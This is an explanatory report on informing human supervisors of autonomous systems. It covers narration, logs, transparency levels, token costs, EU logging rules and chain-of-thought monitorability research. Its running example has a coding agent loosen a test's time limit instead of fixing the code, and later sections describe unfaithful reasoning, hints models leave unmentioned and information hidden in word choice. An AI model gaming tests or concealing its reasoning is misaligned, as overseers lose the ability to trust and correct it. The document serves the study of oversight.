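# The costs of keeping a human supervisor informed: explanations, logs and monitoring of autonomous systems

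## What a supervised autonomous system reports, and to whom

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them for some time without step-by-step instructions. Examples include drones that fly search patterns, cars that keep themselves in their lane and language models that write software. Such a system often has a supervisor, a person who is responsible for it while it runs and can approve, correct or stop it. The supervisor sees only part of the work directly and relies on the system's reports for the rest. These reports may be running commentary, explanations, stored records or warnings. Producing them takes computing power and time, reading them takes attention, and a report may reassure the supervisor without helping them catch a mistake.

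Suppose one software developer supervises five coding agents. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, edit and run code towards a goal the developer has set in ordinary words. Each agent takes 60 actions an hour, such as opening a file, changing a function or running the tests, and after each action it sends the developer a 40-word report of what it did. Together the agents send 300 reports an hour, totalling 12,000 words, so the developer receives a new one every 12 seconds on average.

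The figures are rounded to keep the arithmetic simple, but some developers do work this way. According to Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow* (January 2026), Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, runs five copies of it in numbered terminal tabs and another five to ten in a browser, and uses system notifications to learn when one needs input. Anthropic's product announcement *Agent view in Claude Code* describes a screen with one row for each agent session. The row shows whether the session needs input, what its last response contained and when the developer last dealt with it. From there the developer can open the last turn or the full transcript.

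### In the loop and on the loop

What a supervisor needs from a report depends first on whether the system waits for an answer. A system with a human in the loop stops until the person decides, whereas one with a human on the loop acts while the person watches and may step in. The vocabulary goes back at least to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty's review of artificial intelligence for NASA sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Debates about weapons later refined it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, and a human-on-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it.

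DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using these terms, partly because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on what the loop includes. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if it includes switching the system on and steering the car. If it includes only speed and distance, a driver who watches the system is on the loop. The terms are still usable if one names the decision they apply to. Our developer might let the agents edit files freely but require approval before any change joins the shared code, which would put the developer on the loop for edits and in the loop for merges. DiNapoli also objects that neither term sets a threshold for the quality of the person's involvement, which is harder to answer. A developer who approves every merge unread is in the loop just as much as one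 who checks each line.

An agent that waits for approval has to give the supervisor enough information to say yes or no, and it stands idle until the answer comes. An agent that does not wait reports while it acts or afterwards, and if the supervisor misses the message, the action stands. Speed is the usual reason for preferring the second arrangement. In 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defence command, told US senators that some military systems had to move from humans "in" the loop to humans "on" the loop so that decisions could keep pace with events.

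The supervisor has an active role in either position. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions, defines human oversight as a person's active involvement in monitoring a system's operations and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene if necessary. Monitoring and evaluating require different information. For example, a developer can know exactly what an agent did and still have no basis for judging whether it was a good idea.

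### The forms of output and their readers

A single action can show how the kinds of output differ. The developer has told the third agent to get a failing set of tests to pass. One test sends a request to a payment service and fails if no answer arrives within 5 seconds. The agent raises the limit to 30 seconds, and the test passes.

Narration is text a system writes as it works to tell the supervisor what it is doing: "Raised the time limit in the payment test from 5 to 30 seconds. Running the tests again." An explanation is an account of why the system chose an action: "The payment service needs about 12 seconds to answer in the test environment, so the old limit failed the test even when the code was correct." A trace displays, in order, the system's steps, actions and stated reasons in one task. In this example, it would show that the system read the test, ran it, changed the limit and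 ran it again, but never opened the payment code.

A log is a record of events stored for later search, not for live reading. The entry for this action might include the time, the agent's number, the file, the old and new values, and the result of the run. Chain of thought is the reasoning text a language model generates before it answers or acts. In this case, it might show the agent considering whether to find out why the service is slow, then deciding not to because the instruction concerned only the tests. An automated monitor is a program or model that reads another system's output or internal activity and raises alerts. An alert on the same edit could read: "Agent 3 loosened a test instead of changing the code under test."

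| Form | Main reader | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | The supervisor, now | Knowledge of what is under way, and with it the chance to stop an action before it finishes |
| Explanation | The supervisor, when deciding whether to accept an action | The grounds for telling an odd but sound action from an unsound one |
| Trace | The supervisor, when reviewing a task | The order of steps, and so the point at which a task went wrong |
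| Log | An investigator, later | The means to reconstruct events, including those nobody noticed at the time |
| Chain of thought | An automated monitor, now or later | Evidence of options and motives that leave no mark on the actions |
| Monitor alert | The supervisor, when something looks wrong | The prompt to look at one action among hundreds |

The same text can fit more than one of these rows. Narration serves as a log if someone stores it and searches it a month later, and an interface may print chain of thought inside a trace. The reader's purpose distinguishes the forms more reliably than the wording does.

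IEEE, the engineers' professional association, built a standard on this idea. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive simulation. Level 3 adds a "why did you just do that?" function, and level 4 adds one that answers "what would you do if...?" The investigators' scale starts with a device that records the robot's surroundings. Higher levels require, in order, a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements; the robot's high-level decisions in a standard format; the reasons for those decisions; and, at the top, tools for visualising the log.

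Winfield and colleagues think it is often right for a system to score high for one group and low for another. In their worked example, a fictional hospital cleaning robot, investigators get a log of the robot's high-level decisions. Users get a manual and an interactive guide but no "why" function, because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.

The group that drafted the standard disagreed about whether a log is enough or the reader needs an explanation. An explanation puts events in context, but that context is the system's own interpretation and may be biased or wrong. In the payment test, the log entry "5 to 30" contains no interpretation and helps a hurried reader very little. The explanation helps much more because it makes a claim about the payment service, but that claim could be wrong.

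### Three levels of transparency

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have concentrated on the supervisor's share of this output. Their term for it is transparency: how much of a system's goals, reasons and expected results its interface shows the supervisor. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a report from the US Army Research Laboratory, divided it into three levels. They started from Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a changing scene, grasps what they mean together and then projects what will happen next. The levels set out what an interface has to contain for a supervisor to achieve the same understanding of a machine:

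- Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. For the payment test: "Raising the time limit to 30 seconds so that the tests pass."
- Level 2 covers the reasoning behind the action and the constraints on it: "The service needs about 12 seconds here, and my instructions cover the tests, not the service."
- Level 3 covers projected outcomes, with their likelihood and uncertainty: "The tests should now pass. If the service is also slow for customers, this test will no longer show it."

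Messages in laboratory studies have been shorter. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five studies that varied the level of transparency and quoted some of the messages. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city with an agent's help. The agent's shortest message was "Change to convoy path recommended", and a fuller version added the reason, "Activity in area: Dense Fog". In a study by Stowers and colleagues, participants directed unmanned vehicles. The messages included a prediction, "It is expected that Hawk will arrive the quickest" (Hawk was one of the aircraft), and the fullest version also stated that the length of the search was uncertain and that the agent was assuming a short one.

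The three levels are separate kinds of information, and a supervisor does not always need all of them. In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues do not require this of an interface. They suggest that under time pressure, the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough for a decision, without the reasoning. They also expect each added level to give the supervisor more to read and process. They do not expect more transparency to mean more trust, since a supervisor who learns that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

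All three levels describe the machine and its task. *Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013) had already included more than that. Its category of robot-to-human information is close to the three levels and covers the robot's purpose, its current task and progress, its method of analysis, and its information about its surroundings. In Lyons's example, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. A supervisor who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life can leave it alone, while one who believes it is returning to base will suspect a fault.

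Robot-of-human information concerns the people the robot works with. It consists of the division of labour (which tasks belong to the robot, which belong to the person, and how much autonomy the robot currently has) and the person's condition, such as overload, fatigue or distress. A coding agent's interface could report the division of labour with "Agent 2 is waiting for your approval; the other four will continue without it", and the person's condition with "You approved each of the last 20 requests in under two seconds." *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) later proposed a similar extension of the three-level model, to cover transparency in both directions as agents turn from tools into teammates.

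Lyons also points to training as a channel alongside the interface. A supervisor can learn before the work starts what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions, so the interface does not have to repeat this information every 12 seconds.

### The argument for continuous output

The case for having the five agents narrate all 300 of their hourly actions rests on four premises:

1. The output is true to what the system did.
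2. The supervisor can take it in.
3. Taking it in improves the supervisor's decisions.
4. The improvement is worth more than the computing power and delay that the output costs.

If all four conditions hold, the agents should narrate continuously. This argument applies only to output meant to be read live. A log can be worth keeping for an investigation a year later, even if no supervisor ever opened it.

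The first premise requires more than avoiding false statements. "Fixed the payment test" is arguably accurate but would still mislead a developer who took it to mean that the payment code now works. Under the IEEE draft, information is honest only if it is neither false nor deceptive. The draft also requires a form and level of abstraction that are meaningful to the reader, which covers part of the second premise. The rest of that premise concerns the supervisor's time and attention, which depend on how much else they have to read.

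In the third premise, a better decision means accepting the system's work when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe another possible error, in which the supervisor correctly overrides the system but then makes the wrong correction. The premise also assumes that the supervisor has the power to act. EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not alter how Ofqual applied the algorithm, so its members could not change a grade themselves, however well they understood the algorithm.

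Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold, and any one of the four can fail. The first fails if the developer reads "Fixed the payment test", understands it and acts on it, but the agent only loosened the limit. The second fails if the message is accurate but the developer misses it among the 299 others from that hour. The third fails if the developer reads it carefully but has no idea whether 30 seconds is a reasonable limit, and approves the change as they would have done without the message. The fourth fails if the developer reads the message, sees the problem and restores the old limit, but an automatic check would have rejected the change a minute later anyway, using a fraction of the resources needed to narrate 300 actions.

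## What it costs the system to produce and keep the output

Narrating 300 actions an hour uses computing power in two ways. A language model needs time to write each report, and it then usually processes the report again at every later step because the report stays in the conversation. Both kinds of work are measured in tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so each of the developer's 40-word reports is about 53 tokens.

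### Writing and re-reading

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) describes two phases in how a model handles text. During prefill, the model processes the whole input and computes numbers for each token, known as keys and values, which it needs to relate new text to old. During decoding, it produces its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The whole input is available from the start, so the hardware can work on many tokens at once, which makes prefill faster per token than decoding.

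If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a 53-token report takes slightly more than a second. This delays the action if the agent writes the report first, or the next action if it writes the report afterwards. Over an hour, one agent's 60 reports come to about 3,200 tokens and take 64 seconds to write. A developer would hardly notice a delay of less than 2% of the hour. But a car at 100 km/h covers about 30 metres in the time it takes to write one report, so a system that has to act at once must report afterwards.

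Tokens from re-reading the reports add up faster than tokens from writing them. A language model does not retain the conversation between calls, so the agent's software sends it again at every step. *Silent and Costly* (2026) describes the usual prompt as fixed instructions, followed by descriptions of the available tools and then the conversation so far. The model therefore processes the first report again at each of the 59 later steps, the second at 58, and so on, until the last, which it never re-reads. That makes 60 × 59 / 2, or 1,770, readings of 53 tokens each, for a total of about 94,000 tokens, compared with the 3,200 the agent wrote.

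Writing *n* reports of *m* tokens each leads to *m* × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 tokens of re-reading, so doubling the number of reports roughly quadruples the re-reading. If one agent worked in a single conversation for an eight-hour day, its 480 reports would produce about 6.1 million tokens of re-reading, 65 times the one-hour figure for eight times the work.

Caching removes most of this cost. The provider stores the keys and values it has already computed for the beginning of a prompt. If the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, the provider loads them and the model processes only what is new. Caching suits an agent's conversation because each step adds text at the end and leaves the rest unchanged. According to *Silent and Costly*, caching can cut the price of the repeated input to roughly a tenth and shorten the delay by up to 80%.

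The match has to be exact, so a small change near the top of the prompt forces the model to process everything after it again. Lumer and colleagues list timestamps and session identifiers among the common causes. A designer who wants every report to include the time of day can avoid this by putting the time at the end of the prompt.

Lumer and colleagues also measured the savings from caching, using agents that answered research questions by searching the web repeatedly. They ran 40 sessions for each combination of model and caching method. With the best method for each model, caching reduced the cost by between 41% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 80% (GPT-5.2), and it shortened the wait for the first token by between 6% and 31%. With GPT-4o, caching everything lengthened the wait by about 9%, whereas caching only the fixed instructions shortened it by 31%, probably because storing fresh search results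 took time that later steps did not recover. Most of the savings came from the 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of each prompt. Narration belongs to the growing part that follows, so these percentages do not apply to it directly, and a provider's price list is a better guide.

### The price of an hour's narration

In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed Claude Opus 5.5, a model intended for long coding tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing new text in the cache for five minutes cost $5 per million tokens, and reading it back cost $0.20. The agents in the example act once a minute, so the cache does not lapse between steps. One agent's narration would then cost the following for an hour:

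| Cost of one agent's narration | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the reports | 3,200 | $0.064 | $0.064 |
| Processing each report as input for the first time | 3,100 | $0.013 | $0.016 |
| Processing it again at later steps | 91,000 | $0.363 | $0.018 |
| Total | | $0.44 | $0.10 |

Narration from all five agents would cost about $2.20 an hour without caching and 49 cents with it. If the developer earns $60 an hour, ten minutes of reading costs $10, about twenty times the cached price of the narration. The two would be equal only if the developer earned about $3 an hour. Anthropic warns that its newer models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens than the example assumes, which would raise the 49 cents to about 66 cents but not change the comparison much.

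A customer can also pay to reduce the delay. Anthropic offers a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price. At the maximum speed, an hour's narration by one agent would take about 26 seconds to write instead of 64, and would cost 13 cents instead of 6. The higher price would also apply to everything else the agent read and wrote in that mode.

Waiting for the supervisor to reply can cost more than writing to them. Suppose an agent stops to ask for approval when its conversation is 100,000 tokens long. If the developer answers within five minutes, the model reads the conversation from the cache for 2 cents. If the developer answers after twenty minutes, the cache has expired, and processing and storing the conversation again costs 50 cents. That is about the cost of an hour of narration by all five agents. Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, at $8 per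 million tokens stored, which would still be available after twenty minutes.

Hiding reports on the screen saves the developer's attention but no computing power, since the model has already written them. To keep the model from rereading them, the agent's software can send each report to the developer and leave it out of the conversation. It has to do this from the start, because deleting old reports later changes the text and breaks the cache from the first deletion onward. Without the reports, the agent loses its own notes on what it did, which matters if writing them was improving its work. An automated monitor that reads the reports adds more inference compute, the computing power spent on running a trained model.

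### Explaining systems that do not write

Many autonomous systems produce no text. A drone's obstacle detector, for example, may take in a camera image and output only the probability that something is in the way. Engineers can explain such an output by altering the image and running the model again. They cover one part of the image at a time and note how much the probability changes. After many runs, they fit a simple formula that estimates how much each part contributed. If covering a branch in the upper left corner makes the probability drop sharply, the detector was responding to that branch. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, both rerun a model on altered inputs.

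The explanation is slow because it needs many runs. If one run takes 5 milliseconds and an explanation needs 1,000 of them, the explanation takes 5 seconds. A controller that decides ten times a second will make 50 more decisions in that time. In the 100 milliseconds between decisions, the drone's processor has time for one run to make the decision and 19 more to explain it. Explaining every decision without falling behind would take 50 more processors of the same speed, which the drone would have to carry and power.

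One remedy is for engineers to compute explanations for a range of typical scenes before the flight and have the drone look up the one for the scene closest to what it sees. The lookup is quick, but the stored explanation may be wrong when the scene is unlike any in the collection, which is also when a supervisor most needs an explanation.

Another remedy is for the drone to approximate the explanation, using the 19 spare runs instead of 1,000. Random error in such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it would be about seven times as large. The estimate may still show that the detector was responding to something on the left, but not whether it was a branch or the wire next to it. Engineers can also train a second model to predict the full explanation in a single run. If the prediction is wrong, the supervisor receives a false account of a decision that may have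 been sound.

If nobody needs the explanation during the flight, the drone can save the image and the decision, and an engineer can do the 1,000 runs later for the few decisions that someone asks about. The five-second delay matters little then. This works only if the record includes the exact input and identifies the version of the model that processed it. A language model needs a fuller record because it usually picks its words partly at random, so running it again on the same prompt may produce a different action.

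### What to put in a log, and how much to keep

For the edit to the payment test, an event record could contain:

- the time, with identifiers for the event and for the task it belongs to
- the agent, and the version of the model it was running
- the action, with the old and new values (5 and 30 seconds)
- the instruction or rule that allowed the action
- the result (the test passed)

Engineers can easily leave the instruction or rule behind an action out of a record, because they do not need it to find a bug. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of a record that shows an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted it. They recommend giving every action one identifier that appears in each version of the record, so that a developer's detailed trace and a customer's short notice lead back to the same event.

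The agents' 300 short records an hour, at 500 bytes each, take up 150 kilobytes, or about 300 megabytes over a working year of 2,000 hours. Full traces take up 120 gigabytes over the same year if the software saves the whole prompt at every step and the average prompt is 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes. Most of that is repeated text, which the software can avoid storing by saving only what each step adds. Sensor data is harder to shrink. One drone recording video at 10 megabits a second fills 4.5 gigabytes an hour, or 9 terabytes over the same working year.

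The simplest way to reduce a large volume of records is to keep a random sample. One record in a hundred is enough to estimate how often the agents' tests fail, but a sample that small rarely shows what happened on a particular occasion, because any given record has a 99% chance of having been discarded. Sampling single events also leaves gaps in the sequence of steps, so an engineer who wants to study how tasks unfold should sample whole tasks.

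A better method for supervision is to hold the full trace of each task in temporary storage and decide what to keep once the task is over. Software engineers call this tail-based sampling. The system might keep the trace if a test failed, the developer stopped the agent, a monitor raised an alert or the agent did something irreversible. For all other tasks, it keeps the short records and deletes the trace, except for a small random sample of traces that shows what ordinary work looks like.

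The payment test shows the weakness of this method. The rules would probably discard the trace because the agent finished its task, the test passed and nobody objected. If customers began to complain about slow payments a month later, the short record would still show that the limit had gone from 5 to 30 seconds, but the evidence that the agent never opened the payment code would be gone with the trace. Keeping traces longer reduces this risk but needs more storage. A rule to keep the trace whenever an agent edits a test would have covered this case, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

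Stored records can leak. The output of the payment test might contain the password for the payment service or a customer's card details, and a log that stores the output copies them to a place more people can open. Shi and DiFranzo warn that rich logs can expose credentials, private records and workers' actions to developers and auditors who do not need them. They call for limits on what the logs are used for, who may read them and how long they are kept. A log showing that the developer approved 20 requests in under two seconds each could help to improve the interface, but an employer could use it to discipline them. Caching can also leak information to an attacker who measures response times. Lumer and colleagues cite an audit of 17 providers in which cached prompts produced measurably faster responses.

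### The legal minimum in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires logs from systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and certain systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Writing software does not by itself make a coding agent high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 12* page says that a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The records must help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, and monitor it after it goes on the market and while it is in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who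 verified the result. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record.

Article 19 of the Act (in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation) covers log-keeping by providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name. Article 26(6) (on the European Commission's *Article 26* page) covers log-keeping by deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months of the five coding agents' short records would take up about 150 megabytes, so storage would hardly be the main expense.

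None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not it does.

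The logging provisions do not require anyone to read the logs. A separate paragraph of Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system's operation but leaves most of the detail to the provider's instructions for use.

### Reading later, and checking elsewhere

A log takes none of the developer's attention on the day the agents write it, but it takes time to read later, when someone has a question. In a working month of 160 hours, the five agents produce 48,000 records, and an investigator would need more than 130 hours to read them all at ten seconds each. A search for edits to payment tests might return 60 records, which take ten minutes to read. But the investigator has to suspect the tests before running that search, and has to reconstruct circumstances that the developer could have seen immediately on the day.

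The amount of postponed work depends on how often the question arises. If one task in a hundred leads to a two-hour investigation, the average is a little over a minute per task, which may well be less than the time needed to read every report live. The time saved must be weighed against the harm done in the meantime, which in this example is a month of slow payments.

Shi and DiFranzo make a broader claim, which they call the reduced-supervision paradox. An agent is valuable because nobody has to watch each step, but in their view the work of checking it moves elsewhere. Before the agent starts, someone has to decide what it may touch and which actions need confirmation. While it runs, the system has to save evidence and let people interrupt the agent. Afterwards, someone has to check the result and repair any damage, and the organisation has to be able to respond if someone disputes what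 the agent did. A log provides evidence for handling such a dispute, but it doesn't restore a passenger's cancelled booking.

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents about agents, 46 of them research papers, to see how much of this work is publicly visible. Traces or monitoring were clearly described in 37. Only 6 clearly placed a check before a consequential action, 4 clearly described a checker independent of the agent, and 2 clearly described a way to undo or repair the effects. The sample was not representative, one person did most of the classification, and a company may have controls that it does not publish. Because the counts reflect what agent developers choose to write about and do not measure hours spent checking, the claim that the work moves rests on the argument rather than the audit.

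The argument is convincing about the kinds of work that remain, but it does not establish that the amount stays the same. Shi and DiFranzo themselves accept automated checks for reversible, low-stakes actions. In the payment case, the agent was able to edit the test that was supposed to check its work. An automatic rule against changing time limits in test files would have stopped the edit, but the developer would still have to think of the rule and deal with edits it occasionally blocks by mistake.

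## Reasoning text as both work and evidence

Before raising the time limit in the payment test, the third agent considered in its chain of thought whether to find out why the service was slow. After the edit, it wrote the developer a 40-word report. An engineer could save money by removing either text. Removing the report would not change the edit, because the agent had already made it, but removing the reasoning might have led to a different edit.

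Reasoning text affects the result because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. Asked for 47 × 36, a model can write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282 and that the sum is 1,692. Without those lines, it has to produce the answer directly and is more likely to be wrong. The lines also show a reader where a wrong answer came from.

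In principle, a designer can cut reports without harming the work, but cutting the reasoning risks both harming the work and losing evidence. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a given piece of text is a report or reasoning.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. Anthropic's April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the complaints to three changes the company had made to reduce delay or length.

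On 4 March, Anthropic lowered its agent's default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company restored high effort.

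Claude Code normally keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can see at later steps why it made its edits. On 26 March, Anthropic made a change intended to make old sessions cheaper to resume. The software was supposed to delete older reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. The cache would have expired by then, so the deletion would have wasted no stored work. Because of a fault, the software deleted the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful, repetitive and odd in its choice of tools.

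The repeated deletions also broke the cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so a measure intended to save tokens probably increased token use. The company took more than a week to find the cause, which it fixed on 10 April. In the payment example, an agent with this fault would see that it had raised the time limit to 30 seconds, but not that it had put off finding out why the service was slow. If the test failed again, it might raise the time limit further.

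On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls, which are the agent's actions, to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The 25-word limit applied to narration, the text that looks safest to cut. The developer's 40-word reports would have exceeded that limit. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic's engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

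The 3% figure is weak evidence about the effect of limiting narration alone. It comes from a single evaluation, the instruction also limited final responses, and Anthropic attributes the loss of coding quality to the instruction combined with other prompt changes. Still, a model may well use the text between two actions to plan the next one as well as describe the last. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems.

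### Reasoning that no longer changes the answer

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared models' internal states with their written reasoning and found that a model may settle on an answer early, then keep writing text that contributes little to the decision. The extent of this depended on the model and on how difficult the task was for it. But passages in which a model backtracked or had a sudden insight usually reflected a change in its internal state.

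*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tested two ways to save tokens by cutting off surplus reasoning. The first estimated, while the model was reasoning, the point after which its answer would no longer change, and stopped there. The second cut every chain of thought at a fixed fraction of its length, from 50% to 95%. The fixed cuts lost more accuracy on every dataset that differed from the training data, and the gap was largest on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with long solutions. A word limit is also likely to remove useful reasoning from hard tasks and leave padding in easy ones.

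### Measuring what a monitor can learn

A passage that no longer changes the answer may still help someone work out what the model did. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of a system's behaviour from what the monitor can observe. It depends on whether the system writes down the relevant information and whether the monitor interprets it correctly.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published in December of that year, introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments. They are of three kinds:

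- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the model's input, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect from the reasoning whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
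- In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property from the model's reasoning or actions.

The score, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. Suppose a coding agent does 100 tasks and loosens a test in 40 of them. A monitor that flags 30 of those 40 and clears 54 of the other 60 scores 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that clears everything also scores 0, even though it judges 60 of the 100 tasks correctly. Deciding by coin toss gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is hardly better than guessing.

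Intervention evaluations need to adjust for how often a model would give the hinted answer without the hint. If it gives that answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for only 60 of the 80 percentage points, or three quarters of the hinted answers. The evaluation should not penalize a monitor for finding no sign of the hint in the remaining quarter.

This adjustment caused trouble when a hint had little or no effect. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample the model 30 times with the hint and 30 without. With so few samples, about half of all useless hints appear to work by chance, and the original study kept those cases. The revised method uses 18 of each 30 samples to decide whether the effect is real and the other 12 to calculate the score. In one evaluation, monitorability had seemed to fall late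 in a training run. Under the revised method, too few valid cases remained to report a score for that period, and Guan, Wang and colleagues now regard the fall as an artefact.

OpenAI found most of the leading reasoning models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Giving the monitor more computing power also helped more when it could read the reasoning. Monitorability was weaker on some tests and very low on Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answer to please the user. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) did not noticeably reduce monitorability in two large training runs, but OpenAI warns that these are only two data points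 and that much longer runs might reduce it.

### Two costs called the monitorability tax

A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. To study this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training varied a hundredfold in computing power, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A smaller model thinking for longer could generally match a larger one at low effort while being easier to monitor.

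OpenAI calls the price of this switch a "monitorability tax", but uses the term for two different quantities. One is the extra inference compute that the smaller model needs to reach the same capability. The other is the capability lost by not spending that compute on more reasoning by the larger model. Invented figures show how the two are related:

| Choice | Reasoning tokens | Compute, in units | Time to write | Tasks solved |
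|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 s | 80% |
| Large model, more effort | 1,500 | 6,000 | 30 s | 82% |
| Small model, high effort | 6,000 | 6,000 | 60 s | 80% |

To match the success rate of the large model at low effort, the small model uses 2,000 more units of compute, a tax of 50%. With the same compute as the large model, it solves 2 percentage points fewer tasks, and this loss is the tax. A designer should not add the two figures, because they measure the same switch from different starting points.

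OpenAI mentions that elapsed time may also matter but leaves it out of the comparison. In the table, the small model writes tokens twice as fast as the large one but still takes three times as long as the large model at low effort. That may be acceptable for an overnight coding job, but the developer's agents act once a minute, and the reasoning would take up the whole minute.

The evidence for the trade-off is also limited. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, much like the tasks the models had trained on, so the size of the trade-off could be different on other kinds of tasks.

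### Whether the reasoning is true to the process

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful. The model may settle on its answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the tokens for extra computation that the words do not describe. Or the choice of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would miss.

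These failures need different tests, such as checking whether a known influence appears in the reasoning, altering or removing parts of the reasoning, and rewording it to see whether performance drops. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a full set of these tests.

In the most common test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a line suggesting that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hints that had influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the rate of mentioning them was as low as 25%.

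At a rate like that, a supervisor can use the reasoning to find a problem but not to rule one out. Suppose a model relies on a hint in 100 of 200 answers, mentions it in 25 of those and never mentions it otherwise. A mention then proves that the model relied on the hint. But the model also relied on it in 75 of the 175 answers that don't mention it, so the absence of a mention lowers the probability that it did so only from 50% to 43%.

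Looking for a mention of the hint is an imperfect test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint when it checks its answer at the end, even if the hint had no influence. It also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have missed, and the text might then give its real grounds for choosing that option. A hint might also act as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, as *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests, in which case no single sentence would be the place to mention it.

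Results also vary with the kind of model. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier test in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without a reasoning stage. That test used a single set of questions, and its only hints were about what the user believed.

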